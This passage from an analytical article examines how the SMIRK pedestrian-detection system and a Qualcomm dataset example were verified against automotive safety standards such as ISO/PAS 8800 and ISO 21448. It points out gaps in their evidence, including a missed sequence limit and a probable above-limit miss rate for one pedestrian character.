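The simulator offered eight pedestrian characters. Borg and colleagues sent each of them along the same 616 paths, which differed in speed, direction and distance. They also moved five plain shapes across the road in 20 ways each. They then divided the images by character and shape:

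| Dataset | Pedestrians | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development data | Man in casual clothes, woman in business casual, businessman | Cylinder |
| Internal test data | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | Sphere, cone |
| Verification data | Businesswoman, child, road worker | Cube, pyramid |

One company led the model's development, and engineers from another, Infotiv, led the verification. The Infotiv engineers had no part in the development, so the people were separated as well as the data. But the verification set is new only in who or what crosses the road. The paths, scenery and weather are the same in all three sets. The verification set's 208,884 images come from only 1,888 simulated runs.

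The data includes no camera faults, although one of the project's data requirements calls for examples of "the effects of identified system failure modes". The scripts that generate the data vary the character or shape and its movement, but none damages the image. Borg and colleagues left out attacks because ISO 21448 excludes them. The shapes are the closest the data comes to inputs meant to fool the network. They are useful because a detector trained only on people and empty road has little in its training data that would teach it to distinguish a person from a cone.

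### SMIRK's results

These are the main results on the verification data:

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With the safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections, within 80 metres | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 metres | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 metres | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

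The detector alone produced too many false detections to meet that limit, so SMIRK needs the safety cage. The safety cage rejected every shape, but it also rejected some people. Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements.

The figures don't fully support that conclusion. The written requirement for sequences requires 99% of them to have no more than one miss, which allows 1% to fail, but the results table uses a limit of 3%. With the safety cage, 2.3% of sequences failed, so the component met the 3% limit but not the 1% limit.

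According to the published counts, the safety cage rejected 2,762 correct detections, all within 50 metres of the car, and 2,546 of these were of the road worker. The child appears in about 29,000 images at that range. If the road worker appears about as often, SMIRK missed him in almost 9% of those images, which is above the 7% limit. His clothes may have looked too different from those of the three people in the development data. Borg and colleagues separately examined only the results for children, on whom the detector alone had done worst, and found that these results met the limits.

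These rejections matter because SMIRK's safety cage is designed to keep rejecting an object once it has rejected it, whatever later frames show. A single mistaken rejection of a road worker could therefore stop the car from braking for him at all.

The team then tested the whole system in the simulator. They used pairwise selection to reduce 2,430 combinations of conditions to 25 runs with a pedestrian, and 324 combinations to 13 runs with a shape. SMIRK braked in all 25 pedestrian runs, including four with the road worker. It still hit the pedestrian in two of them, because the person started only 15 or 20 metres away. It never braked for a shape. The team repeated all 38 runs with small random changes, and SMIRK again passed.

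These runs were less separate from development than the verification images. Four of the 25 used the businessman, a character from the detector's training data, and nine used characters from the internal test data. The 13 shape runs are also too few to estimate the rate of ghost braking precisely. Even if they were a random sample, they could only rule out a rate above about 21% with 95% confidence.

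Borg and colleagues report several other limits. The simulated scenes contained only what someone had added, so the detector encountered very few things that weren't pedestrians. All the pedestrians had the same radar signature, and all the shapes shared another. The safety cage was so unreliable at close range that the team switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away. The companies involved worried about liability, so the project largely removed the record of which partner had contributed what, although assurance cases normally depend on such records.

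Publishing everything let outsiders check the safety case. The problems with the sequence limit and the road worker are visible only because the team released detailed counts. But anyone can now train on the verification data, so a team that improves SMIRK will need new characters, and preferably a new road, to test the result.

### A worked dataset case

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm show how a company might check a dataset against written requirements in the style of ISO/PAS 8800. Their example is a dataset for semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of an image.

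One requirement is that the training and validation data contain at least 10,000 images, all of them annotated. Another is that no annotated pedestrian be more than 70% hidden. A sample at exactly 70% meets this limit, but a measurement error could cause it to fail.

These checks can catch mistakes, but they test the dataset's records more than its value as safety evidence. Reviewers are supposed to confirm that 10,000 images are statistically adequate for the operational domain, but the example doesn't include a calculation to show this. The limit on how much of a pedestrian can be hidden prevents bad labels, but it also excludes people who are mostly behind a parked car, whom a driver would want the system to notice. These cases could go in a separate group with their own expected response.

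The part closest to a safety validation set concerns shadows. Engineers know from experience that vision systems can mistake shadows for obstacles. Abbaspour and colleagues propose generating hazardous shadow scenes with a simulator or a generative model and adding them to the test data. They present this as evidence that the system meets its safety requirements in extreme conditions. But they don't report how many scenes to add or how any model performed on them, so the example shows where such evidence would go but doesn't provide it. The example includes no sensor faults or attacks, and they leave dataset security to future research.

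They reviewed well-known driving datasets for documented evidence of each ISO/PAS 8800 property. They found partial evidence of independence in KITTI and none in nuScenes or the Waymo Open Dataset. The only explicit evidence came from Lilja and colleagues' study of repeated streets. A company that builds on these public datasets therefore has to establish independence itself.

### Where practice and guidance diverge

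Some of these shortcomings would be fairly easy to fix. The project's own requirements called for failure modes, so the SMIRK team could have run its verification images through a program that adds dead pixels or lost rows. It could also have built a second road in the simulator. Neither step needs new research, although testers would have to check that the artificial faults resemble real ones.

Other parts of the guidance call for things that nobody has convincingly shown how to do. ISO/PAS 8800 calls for completeness, but Abbaspour and colleagues list it among the open challenges because the space of possible inputs is so complex. They also warn that retraining can unpredictably affect properties already verified. If so, a team has to repeat at least some of the tests after an update, because it can't assume that its earlier evidence still holds. Under ISO 21448, companies judge whether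 the risk from unknown scenarios is small enough. A test set can't measure that risk any better than it can measure the risk from unknown kinds of fault.

There is also disagreement about what counts as success. The ED-324 presentation describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". According to Borg and colleagues' summary, Willers and colleagues argue that accuracy figures can't determine whether a system is safe, and that there is no settled way to decide when a safety case covers a concern well enough. SMIRK's results support their caution. Its overall miss rate was less than half the limit, but its miss rate for one of the three people in the set was probably above the limit.

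Regulators know that the methods are incomplete. EASA's notice *Artificial Intelligence* describes a two-year research project in which the agency had Airbus Protect and two partners look for concrete ways to comply with its ideas on "learning assurance". The ED-324 committee is also preparing a report on use cases to show how companies can apply the standard. The report was due in the second quarter of 2026, around the same time as the standard, but EUROCAE now lists it for 30 June 2027, six months after the standard's current target date.
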